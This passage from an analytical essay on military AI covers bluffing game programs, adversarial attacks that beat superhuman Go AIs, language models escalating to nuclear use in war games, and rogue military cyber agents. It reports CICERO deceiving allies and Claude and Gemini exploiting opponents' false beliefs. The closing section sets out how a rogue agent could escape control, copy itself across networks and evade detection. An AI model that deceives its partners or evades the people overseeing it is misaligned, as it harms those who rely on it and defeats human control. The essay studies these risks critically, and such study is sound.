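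Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would bring them under existing treaties that keep such weapons off the seabed and out of space. Kallenborn also wants to extend to swarms a UN resolution that obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. The label might shift public opinion too. In a 2012 poll, 17 percent of Americans thought their country should get involved militarily in Syria, but 63 percent would have supported it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

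The term "weapon of mass destruction" has no agreed definition. Kallenborn cites a review that found 20 definitions in the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, which doesn't help classify a new type. Others go by the amount of destruction, which would include the airliners used in the September 11 attacks.

The University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* quotes the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus, who accepts that there may be a case for banning small autonomous weapons but doubts that they are comparable to weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn agrees that swarms could never match the largest hydrogen bombs. He thinks a very large swarm could do as much harm as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but no swarm has come close to that.

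Kallenborn's second reason for the label may not last. The Future of Life Institute's post predicts that autonomous weapons will get better at telling people apart, and raises the concern that this will make someone more willing to use them, for instance against one ethnic group. If so, better software would weaken his case while making the weapons more dangerous to the people they target.

The word "swarm" also implies coordination, which is useful against an opponent with defences, but the scaling argument requires only many machines that can each work alone. Kallenborn allows for this and says his reasoning would extend to any autonomous weapon capable of causing mass casualties.

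Russell has considered drawing the line by size instead. An 1868 declaration banned small exploding projectiles, such as bullets that burst inside the body, but allowed larger shells. A similar rule could ban small autonomous weapons aimed at people and let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Trager, in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, suggests stopping the spread of the weapons without banning them, because the major powers won't give up something so useful. Russell would still prefer a total ban, because he expects manufacturers to keep pushing against any size limit and a black market to supply whatever it forbids.

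## Programs that bluff, dogfight and play Go

None of the weapons described so far chooses its moves by predicting what an opponent believes. Some game-playing programs do, or behave as if they did, and the best of them now bluff better than human champions, though they can do little else. But being good at a game doesn't make a program robust. The strongest Go programs play far better than any human, yet they have lost to simple tricks that an amateur would recognize.

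### Why a program learns to bluff

Suppose Alice and Bob each put one coin in a pot. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and looks at it without showing Bob. She can fold, which gives Bob the pot, or bet one more coin. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his coin, or match the bet and see the card. If he matches, Alice wins the pot with a high card and Bob wins it with a low one.

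Alice should always bet with a high card. If she never bets with a low one, Bob can fold every time she bets. She then wins one coin with each high card and loses one with each low card, so she only breaks even. If she bets with every low card, Bob can match every time, so she wins two coins with each high card, loses two with each low one, and again breaks even.

She can do better in between. Let *b* be the share of low cards on which she bluffs. Her average gain per hand is

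- ½ × 1 + ½ × [*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1)] = *b*, if Bob always folds to a bet
- ½ × 2 + ½ × [*b* × (−2) + (1 − *b*) × (−1)] = (1 − *b*)/2, if Bob always matches it

Bob will choose whichever is worse for her, so she should make the two equal, which gives *b* = 1/3.

| How often Alice bluffs with a low card | Bob's best reply | Alice's average gain per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | 0 |
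| 1 time in 3 | Makes no difference | 1/3 of a coin |
| 2 times in 3 | Always match | 1/6 of a coin |
| Always | Always match | 0 |

The right bluffing rate for a pot *P* and a bet *s* is *s*/(*P* + *s*), so if Alice bet two coins instead of one, she should bluff half the time.

If Bob plays well, Alice loses one coin on average with a low card whether she bluffs or gives up. Bluffing still improves her overall result because Bob then has to match some of her bets, including some she makes with a high card.

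A program can find this strategy without any concept of lying. In self-play, a program plays against itself many times and shifts towards the moves that led to wins. If the copy in Bob's seat folds too often, betting on low cards wins, and the program bluffs more. Bob's copy then gains by matching more bets, which makes bluffing less profitable. The learning can cycle between too much bluffing and none, so designers damp the swings to make the program settle near a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone. In this game's equilibrium, Alice bluffs on a third of her low cards and Bob matches two-thirds of her bets.

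All of this depends on the card being hidden. In chess or Go, both players see the whole board, so the best move is still the best even if the opponent knows it is coming.

### Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

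*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that Google's DeepMind trained entirely by self-play. To stabilise the learning, the researchers penalised the program for straying from a reference strategy, trained it until its strategy settled, made that strategy the new reference, and repeated the process.

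DeepNash learned to bluff, making weak pieces look strong and strong pieces look weak. In one game it chased a strong enemy piece with a weak scout, as though the scout were its strongest piece. The human attacked the scout with his spy, which can capture the strongest piece, and lost the spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real strongest piece so openly that the opponent took it for a bluff, attacked it and lost a valuable piece.

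DeepNash keeps no explicit estimate of what its opponent thinks, so it only loosely fits the definition of tactical cunning. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "bluffing" because a human observer would. Its opponents still formed false beliefs and lost pieces because of them.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in April 2022 and ranked third there. The result was weaker than it looked because, as *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out, most players had already left the site and the remaining opponents didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

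Sokota and colleagues then built a stronger program, Ataraxos. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The researchers spread the games over three weeks and paid Niemeijer extra for wins and draws. They also told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could reuse any weakness he found. Human players noticed that Ataraxos used some common bluffs sparingly but tried others that they considered far too risky.

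Ataraxos is cunning but not adaptable. It followed one fixed strategy throughout, but the randomness in that strategy made it hard to predict. It did well against an adaptive human, although 20 games against one person is an easier test than playing a program trained only to find its weaknesses.

Sokota and colleagues estimate that training Ataraxos would cost less than $8,000, while training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

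One of their experiments shows how planning can go wrong. Before each move, Ataraxos plays out possible continuations, using its own strategy for both sides. This look-ahead raised its rating from 2095 to 2218. But when the researchers removed a constraint that kept its choices close to the trained strategy, the rating fell to 1733, well below its rating without look-ahead. The program was exploiting habits of its simulated opponent that real opponents didn't share.

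Researchers have since used little computing power to reach superhuman play in a faster kind of game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) spent seven days on four graphics processors training a program to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

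### CICERO and its allies

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make alliances they can't enforce, and then all move at once. Meta's program CICERO (2022) combined a planner with a language model that wrote its messages, so it could deceive people in words as well as in moves.

*AI Deception* (2023) found deception in CICERO's games that Meta's own paper had not reported. Playing France, CICERO made a commitment to another player that it never intended to keep, and it finished that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Playing Austria, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. It also told one player a lie that implied it was a person with a girlfriend.

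"Never intended" is a strong claim to make about a program. A broken promise doesn't by itself show a plan to deceive, because the program may have made an offer and then found a better move. The France case is better evidence because the commitment was false when CICERO made it. CICERO deceived a supposed ally, and no person told it to deceive that player.

It is less clear how much the talking helped. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that CICERO won 20 of 24 further games. Copies of CICERO filled every seat that a human didn't. With 69 human players over the 24 games, the copies held about 59 percent of the seats. Their 20 wins are still clearly better than the 14 or so expected if everyone had been equally good. The study credits CICERO with superhuman strategy but leaves open whether it communicates as well as a person. Humans could usually tell which players were CICERO,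 and they were adapting to it, since those who had met it before were better at spotting it.

Current language models are much more fluent than CICERO's, and they too deceive opponents in simulated crises.

### Dogfights with a helpful enemy

In August 2020 the US military research agency DARPA staged simulated dogfights in which a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none. The aircraft fought with guns only, and the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position and movement, which a real enemy would try to hide. The contest therefore tested flying and aiming much more than guessing or bluffing.

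Flight tests followed in the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments. It began flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 the Air Force Secretary rode in an AI-controlled F-16 while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, mock dogfights within visual range are now routine, and the next step is combat beyond visual range.

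Cunning matters in long-range air combat because a pilot often doesn't know whether the other side has detected him, and a turn may be a retreat or a feint. Sweden flew an early test of AI in this kind of combat over the Baltic in May and June 2025. The German company Helsing (2025) says that its program Centaur, trained by self-play, flew a Saab Gripen E against another Gripen in a long-range scenario and told the pilot when to fire. The Gripen's own sensors tracked the target, according to Airframer, and on the third flight the testers varied the speeds, angles and starting positions. These variations tested Centaur's robustness to conditions that the testers chose, but an enemy would choose different ones.

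Programs flying American test aircraft have usually had easier data to work with. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers often feed the program simulated sensor data, and the target may exist only as a data file. This lets them test one part at a time, but it removes the noise and gaps found in real data.

The X-62A moved on to live data in April 2026. An infrared sensor tracked a crewed T-38 training jet, and the program used the readings to steer 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company doesn't give the number of attempts, and it describes intercepts rather than fights. Following a real jet by its heat is a clear advance on following a data file, but it is little evidence of how the program would perform against a pilot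 who is releasing flares, jamming or setting a trap.

In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI program was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot sits in the cockpit and can take back control with a switch. The general managing the project said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the "extreme fog and friction of modern warfare".

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

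Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture stones by surrounding them. Both players can see the whole board. Programs have been far better than people for years. If skill against strong opponents made programs robust, Go programs should be robust.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, rather than to play Go well. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then to surround the ring and capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

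The attacker won 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans. Searching longer helped KataGo only somewhat. When it examined ten million positions before each move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet almost any amateur Go player can beat the attacker.

People could copy the trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied how the attacker played and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Others have used the same method against several other leading programs. Like the Marines with their cardboard box, they needed a tactic that the programs' training had not covered, but in this case it took a machine to find one.

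KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training, and the original attacker stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The table gives the new attackers' best reported win rates at two settings for how many positions the defending program examined per move.

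| Defence | 512 positions | 65,536 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 81% | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | – | 78% |

The settings in the first two rows involved different attackers, and the first row also involved two versions of KataGo. The 91 percent came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. Nearly all the other successful attacks were versions of the old ring. KataGo's developer said the same of two of the variants in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. A person who has learned to watch for the ring can handle every version, but the programs didn't generalise from one to the next.

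Each defence worked well against attacks it had already faced and made new attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 percent of games at the lower setting won only 4 percent when the program examined 4,096 positions. But training that attacker had taken less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defender, so an attacker with more computing could try again.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a better result with a network designed to take in the whole board. It cut the original attacker's success rate from 70 to 24 percent in a test on 24 of that attacker's games. An attacker trained against the new network would probably do better, given what happened to the other defences.

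More recent work suggests why the weakness persists. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studied programs trained like the Go ones, on games where researchers could calculate who should win. Sometimes a program won from a losing position because its opponent, a copy of itself, failed to exploit the mistake, and so it learned to rate the position as good. Two copies with the same blind spot can play forever without discovering it. Extra training signals based on the mathematics of perfect play fixed the problem in one game, but nobody has such a formula for Go, let alone for a battle.

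No Go program has yet been shown to withstand every newly trained attacker. But Tseng and colleagues tested versions of KataGo from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

### From the board to the battlefield

A military planning program trained to win could also learn feints that nobody programmed into it, because bluffing requires only hidden information and something to gain, and war has plenty of both. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train, so money won't be much of an obstacle.

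The simulator will be the obstacle for military programs. Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games, all played under the exact rules of Stratego. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". An air force can simulate a jet's flight very well, but it has to guess how an enemy's radar crews will behave under pressure or what a new jammer does. A program trained on wrong guesses may learn bluffs that work only in the simulator, much as Ataraxos without its brake played well against an opponent who didn't exist.

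Alice can calculate her bluffing rate because she knows what Bob stands to lose, but governments often misjudge what an enemy values. Bluffing at the wrong rate either fools nobody or provokes a response neither side wanted. A war also has no fixed list of moves, so an enemy could try to cut the computer's power or bribe its operator, which Niemeijer couldn't do.

The failures in Go may carry over to war better than the successes. Tseng and colleagues argue that if programs can't be made robust in a game with simple rules and superhuman players, making them robust in the open world will probably be harder. This seems right about the program's own weaknesses, because an opponent can try many more things on a battlefield.

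But the Go attackers could practise for as long as they liked against an unchanging copy of the program, which an enemy usually can't do. An army can keep its software secret and change it often. This gives some protection, but secrecy can fail, as the captured T5 torpedoes and the Russian drone's unencrypted code showed. An enemy who recovers one intact weapon could take its time searching for the weapon's blind spot, and the Go results suggest that one round of retraining may not remove it.

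## Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The Stratego program DeepNash bluffs without explicitly estimating what its opponent believes. A language model can write down such an estimate and advise a government in plain words. Even without a weapon, and without betraying its own side, it could do harm by recommending escalation to a leader who trusts it or by sending signals that the other side misreads.

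The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games totalling 329 turns and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

### How the game worked

The states were fictional, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more nuclear weapons and Beta had a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model took three steps:

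1. It assessed the situation, including how far it could trust the opponent's word and how well the opponent could read it.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal, which announced a move, and a private action, which didn't have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options with numerical values that the models couldn't see. Returning to pre-crisis positions was worth 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the higher-valued option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats to destroy cities earned their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave a player who wanted full value from such threats a reason to use one.

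Payne concludes that willingness to escalate often mattered more than military strength. This result follows partly from his scoring rules, which reward whichever player escalates further.

He also added accidents. When a model chose anything from nuclear signalling upwards, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the computer would replace its choice with one up to three steps higher, never lower. A critique on an internet forum, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents caused two of the tournament's three strategic nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. In the third, Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately.

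### What happened in 95 percent of the games

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's own headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the figure to signalling. The paper contains both findings. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons, and in 20, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike.

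The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high. Payne counts every action worth 450 or more as tactical nuclear use, but two of the options above that threshold are threats. A game in which one side threatened to destroy cities and neither side used a nuclear weapon would therefore count as nuclear use. The paper mentions only three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use, so the overcount is probably small.

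The share of games with nuclear use is also a poor measure of how often the models chose it. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, 96 percent of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.9³¹). According to the forum critique, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons on at most 11 percent of its moves. Nuclear use was therefore uncommon on any given turn but very likely by the end of a crisis, and the likelihood over the whole crisis matters more for a real war.

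Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models never chose any of them. The mildest move they made was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 7 percent of actions.

Nuclear pressure seldom made an opponent back down either. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, a category whose mildest actions are announcements. For actions rated 450 or more, the paper gives the rate as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another. Payne's summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), wrongly applies the 25 percent figure to tactical nuclear use.

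### Words and deeds

The table's win counts exclude games between copies. A signal or forecast counts as close if it was within 50 points of the actual move.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| All wins | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Action close to signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
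| Action stronger than signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action milder than signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Forecast close to opponent's move | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecast at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

Payne thinks Claude built up trust and then exploited it. Its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time when they were rated below 200. They went beyond its signals 70 percent of the time when rated between 200 and 500, and 60 percent of the time above 500. In one game, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but instead threatened to destroy major cities.

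The 50-point rule exaggerates this pattern. Conventional options are mostly 10 points apart, so a model could announce limited sanctions (20), launch air strikes (60) and still be counted as keeping its word. Between a nuclear threat (350) and a final nuclear warning (950), neighbouring options are at least 100 points apart, so a one-step difference counts as a broken signal. The rule can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-5.2 was scored by the same rule and more often did less than it had announced.

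Accidents also make the numbers harder to interpret. On the last move of one game, GPT-5.2 signalled and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne presents this as a surprise strike by GPT-5.2. The tournament had 46 turns with accidents, and the models' actions went well beyond their signals on roughly 105 moves. If Payne counted the other accidents in the same way, they could account for up to two-fifths of those moves.

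A false signal may not have been able to mislead anyone about the move it described. One appendix suggests that opponents could weigh a signal before acting, but another states that they saw it only on the next turn, along with the action. If the second is right, the models could deceive only through their track records. GPT-5.2's record of restraint did lead Gemini to predict a conventional attack just before a nuclear one. But a player that was sincerely restrained and then changed its plan would leave the same record as one that had planned an ambush, a problem that also came up with CICERO's broken promises.

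The private reasoning is better evidence of cunning. Before one large escalation, Claude wrote that its rival probably expected more restraint and that the move "exploits that miscalculation". This closely fits the definition of tactical cunning, because Claude predicted what its opponent believed and chose a move to take advantage of it.

The design invited such reasoning. It gave each model separate places for statements and actions, and asked it every turn how well the opponent judged its credibility. It also told the model playing Beta that its leader was cunning, unpredictable and full of bravado. When Gemini, playing Beta, wrote about projecting "unpredictable bravado", it was nearly repeating its instructions. Payne answers that the models kept their different styles when they swapped sides. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 percent of turns, Claude on 14 percent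 and GPT-5.2 on none. The design may therefore explain why the models thought about deception at all, but not why they differed.

The forecasts are hard to judge because Payne doesn't compare them with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move. One of the failures he highlights was also partly due to a simulated accident. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and suffered a strategic nuclear attack, but GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which is a threat, before the accident turned it into an attack.

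### The reversal under deadlines

Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. With a deadline, the median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one.

Game theory offers a reason. On a turn that players know is the last, restraint can no longer bring later benefits and an opponent can no longer punish aggression. In a race for mineral deposits that ended on turn 15, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that a known end point led to conflict every time in a simpler game.

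Chance is an unlikely explanation. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. But the deadline games also had different stories. In one, the players read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another, that they must consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the story. The mineral race is the clearest test of the deadline's effect because its text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in that scenario, which is reason to take the effect seriously, but two games are too few to measure it.

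Payne suspects that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation instead of a firm prohibition. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

### Other models, other games

Language models had also escalated in earlier war games. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run simulated countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

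Payne's study had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave both models and national-security experts a US–China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Payne contrasts his models with real leaders, who have avoided nuclear use since 1945. But those leaders had cities to lose, and people playing a game that rewards escalation might also escalate.

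Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models but little about human crises. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. This is a good argument against using the games to predict what people would do, but it doesn't make the models any safer as advisers, because the same writing would shape the advice they gave a government.

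Two studies from August 2026 show how much results depend on the set-up. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose among five responses to each of 76 escalation scenarios, with real countries in the leading role. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, compared with 40 percent if the answers were picked at random.

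Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in 93 to 100 percent of runs when only its side had nuclear weapons, the other side couldn't retaliate, and the prompt said that the leadership expected to win. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English but 17 percent in Japanese.

War on the Rocks describes a calmer game between two nuclear-armed states. The game's designers expected escalation after reading Rivera and Payne, but in the first two rounds the players set their own agendas and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons.

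A defence ministry therefore can't measure a model's aggressiveness once and rely on the result. Even when Jensen and colleagues asked the same model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. All the models in Payne's tournament also have newer successors, which may behave differently.

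### How advice could lead to war

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Language models could still influence those decisions. Payne told Axios that armed forces already use language models to advise human strategists. A planner might ask a model for a list of options, and a president might then choose from that list. If the model avoids concessions, as the models in Payne's games did, it may rank them last or leave them out.

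A model could plausibly cause harm through its advice, but the president could still ignore that advice. None of these experiments measured whether a model's recommendation changes what a human leader decides, and Jensen and colleagues list this question as future work.

Reading a model's explanation may be a weak safeguard. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that a prompt encouraging coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 percent in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Some models wrote about dialogue and legal norms while choosing coercive actions. An official who read the explanation but skimmed the recommendation could approve something much harsher than the explanation suggested, even if the model was not trying to deceive its operators.

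The second route is misreading by the other side. After accidents in Payne's games, no model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended, although the game prompted it to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Real governments have telephones and diplomats, which the game lacked, but these help less if an AI adviser recommends silence after an accident.

A model could also mislead planners about an enemy. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. If it doesn't, a government that used a model to play North Korea in exercises would learn to expect threats that North Korea might not make.

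### Escalation through speed

Simple automatic systems can escalate without predicting or deceiving anyone, because they react to one another faster than people can step in. A well-documented example comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, an American fund's program began selling about $4.1 billion worth of stock-market futures, aiming for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones share index was down about 9 percent at its lowest point that day. An automatic five-second trading pause stopped the fall in futures, and most prices soon recovered. This is the regulators' account, and others dispute how much the fund's program mattered.

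Two armies with automatic defences could get into a similar loop if each system treated the other's response as a new attack. They would have no exchange to pause both sides or undo the damage afterwards. Speed also puts pressure on people. Edward Geist of the research organisation RAND, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018), warned that AI might make leaders think they will lose if they hesitate. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that an AI adviser could add to that pressure.

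A pause stops a loop like the one in 2010 because the programs have no plan to resume afterwards. It would do less against a cunning player. Payne's models had no time limit within a turn, and the two sides together wrote about 2,400 words of reasoning per turn, yet they still escalated. In the game against a copy of itself, Gemini reasoned after an accident that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use that belief to secure its territorial gains.

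## When the AI system itself is the enemy

The models in those nuclear crises tried to mislead a rival state, but a system that turned on the people who deployed it would have to get past them. Two 2025 papers give very different requirements for such a system to be dangerous. Dubber and Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that an AI agent built for cyberattacks could cause a catastrophe once it reaches a basic level of robustness. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND conclude in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system would need four things to wipe out humanity, including the ability to persuade or deceive people.

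Part of the gap comes from the size of the harm each considers. Dubber and Lazar use a definition of catastrophe that starts at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people. The RAND team counted only human extinction, which would mean about 35,000 times as many deaths. Both could be right, since a system might be able to kill hundreds of thousands of people and still be far from able to kill everyone.

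### Why a network is easier than a battlefield

Dubber and Lazar describe military cyber agents, which are fully autonomous AI systems that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks. They worry that a government could lose control of one, either because an operation goes wrong or because the agent escapes during development.

A rogue tank or drone soon runs out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts, so Dubber and Lazar think losing control of one would be "more like an industrial accident". Software needs only electricity and computers, which its victims supply. It can also copy itself, and once copies are running on many networks, defenders have to find every one instead of switching off a single data centre.

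Networks are also easier for an AI system to perceive than the physical world. The Squad X robot had to work out from an image whether a moving fir tree was a Marine. Data on a network travel in small packets that follow published rules, and each packet carries labels that a program can read directly, such as its source and destination.

This helps more with ordinary surprises than with hostile ones, because a label that is easy to read can also be easy to fake. Dubber and Lazar themselves suggest luring rogue agents into decoy computers, where defenders could study and contain them. An agent that trusts what it reads may be as easy to fool with a decoy computer as a pilot is with an inflatable tank.

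Dubber and Lazar take the objection about fragility seriously. Large AI models mishandle unusual inputs, can fail outright in situations nobody anticipated, and would face an enemy who feeds them false data. An agent might therefore stall, attack the wrong thing or give itself away. They reply that much simpler programs have already done enormous damage. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer), spread around the world in 2017. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes and neither could adapt, yet together they caused more than $14 billion in damage. A system that could read responses and change its approach should be more effective, so fragility doesn't rule out a catastrophe "once basic robustness thresholds are crossed".

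They don't say where the threshold lies. Epidemics offer one way to make the idea precise. Suppose each copy of an agent tries *n* networks before defenders remove it, and works in a share *q* of them. The average number of new copies that each copy makes is then

*R* = *n* × *q*

The agent spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The table starts with 100 copies and uses invented numbers.

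| Networks each copy tries | Share in which it works | *R* | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.8 | Dies out after about 500 copies in total |
| 20 | 6% | 1.2 | About 3,800 copies in the 20th generation, and still growing |
| 10 | 6% | 0.6 | Dies out after about 250 copies in total |

An agent that fails in 94 networks out of 100 could still spread, so Dubber and Lazar are right that a fragile system can be dangerous. But in the last row the same agent dies out because defenders remove its copies twice as fast. How robust an agent must be to be dangerous therefore depends on the defenders as well as the software.

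The 2017 worms mostly hit organisations that were slow to defend themselves. About two months before the outbreak, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The worms are therefore good evidence of what a simple machine can do to a passive opponent, but weaker evidence of what it can do to one who responds. The harm was also mostly financial. To kill as many people as the tsunami did, an agent would have to disable things like power and water for a long time.

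Dubber and Lazar expect governments to aim their agents at these services, because threatening the services is a powerful form of coercion. They think smaller countries may want an automatic system that would retaliate even if an attack killed their leaders or cut them off. They also think an arms race would push governments to deploy such agents before testing them properly. These are predictions, and when Dubber and Lazar wrote in mid-2025, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

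Copying may be the weakest step in the argument. A worm of a few hundred kilobytes runs on any office computer, but a leading language model needs a lot of specialised hardware and creates a lot of traffic when sent across a network. Dubber and Lazar answer that several data thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed. But an agent that spreads has to go undetected many times. If each transfer had a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, 20 in a row would have only a 12 percent chance. Discovering one copy wouldn't remove the others, though it would warn people to look for them.

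An agent could instead split itself across many distant computers. Dubber and Lazar concede that this would make it slow and hard to coordinate, but they think these are engineering problems that well-funded governments could solve within a few years.

### The December 2026 network test

In 2025, Dubber and Lazar thought the technology's biggest gap was autonomous decision-making late in an attack. AI agents had done well in competitions, but in settings much tidier than real networks.

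On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a more realistic exercise. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. The models received a goal that amounted to taking control of the company's research systems, but no instructions on how to reach it.

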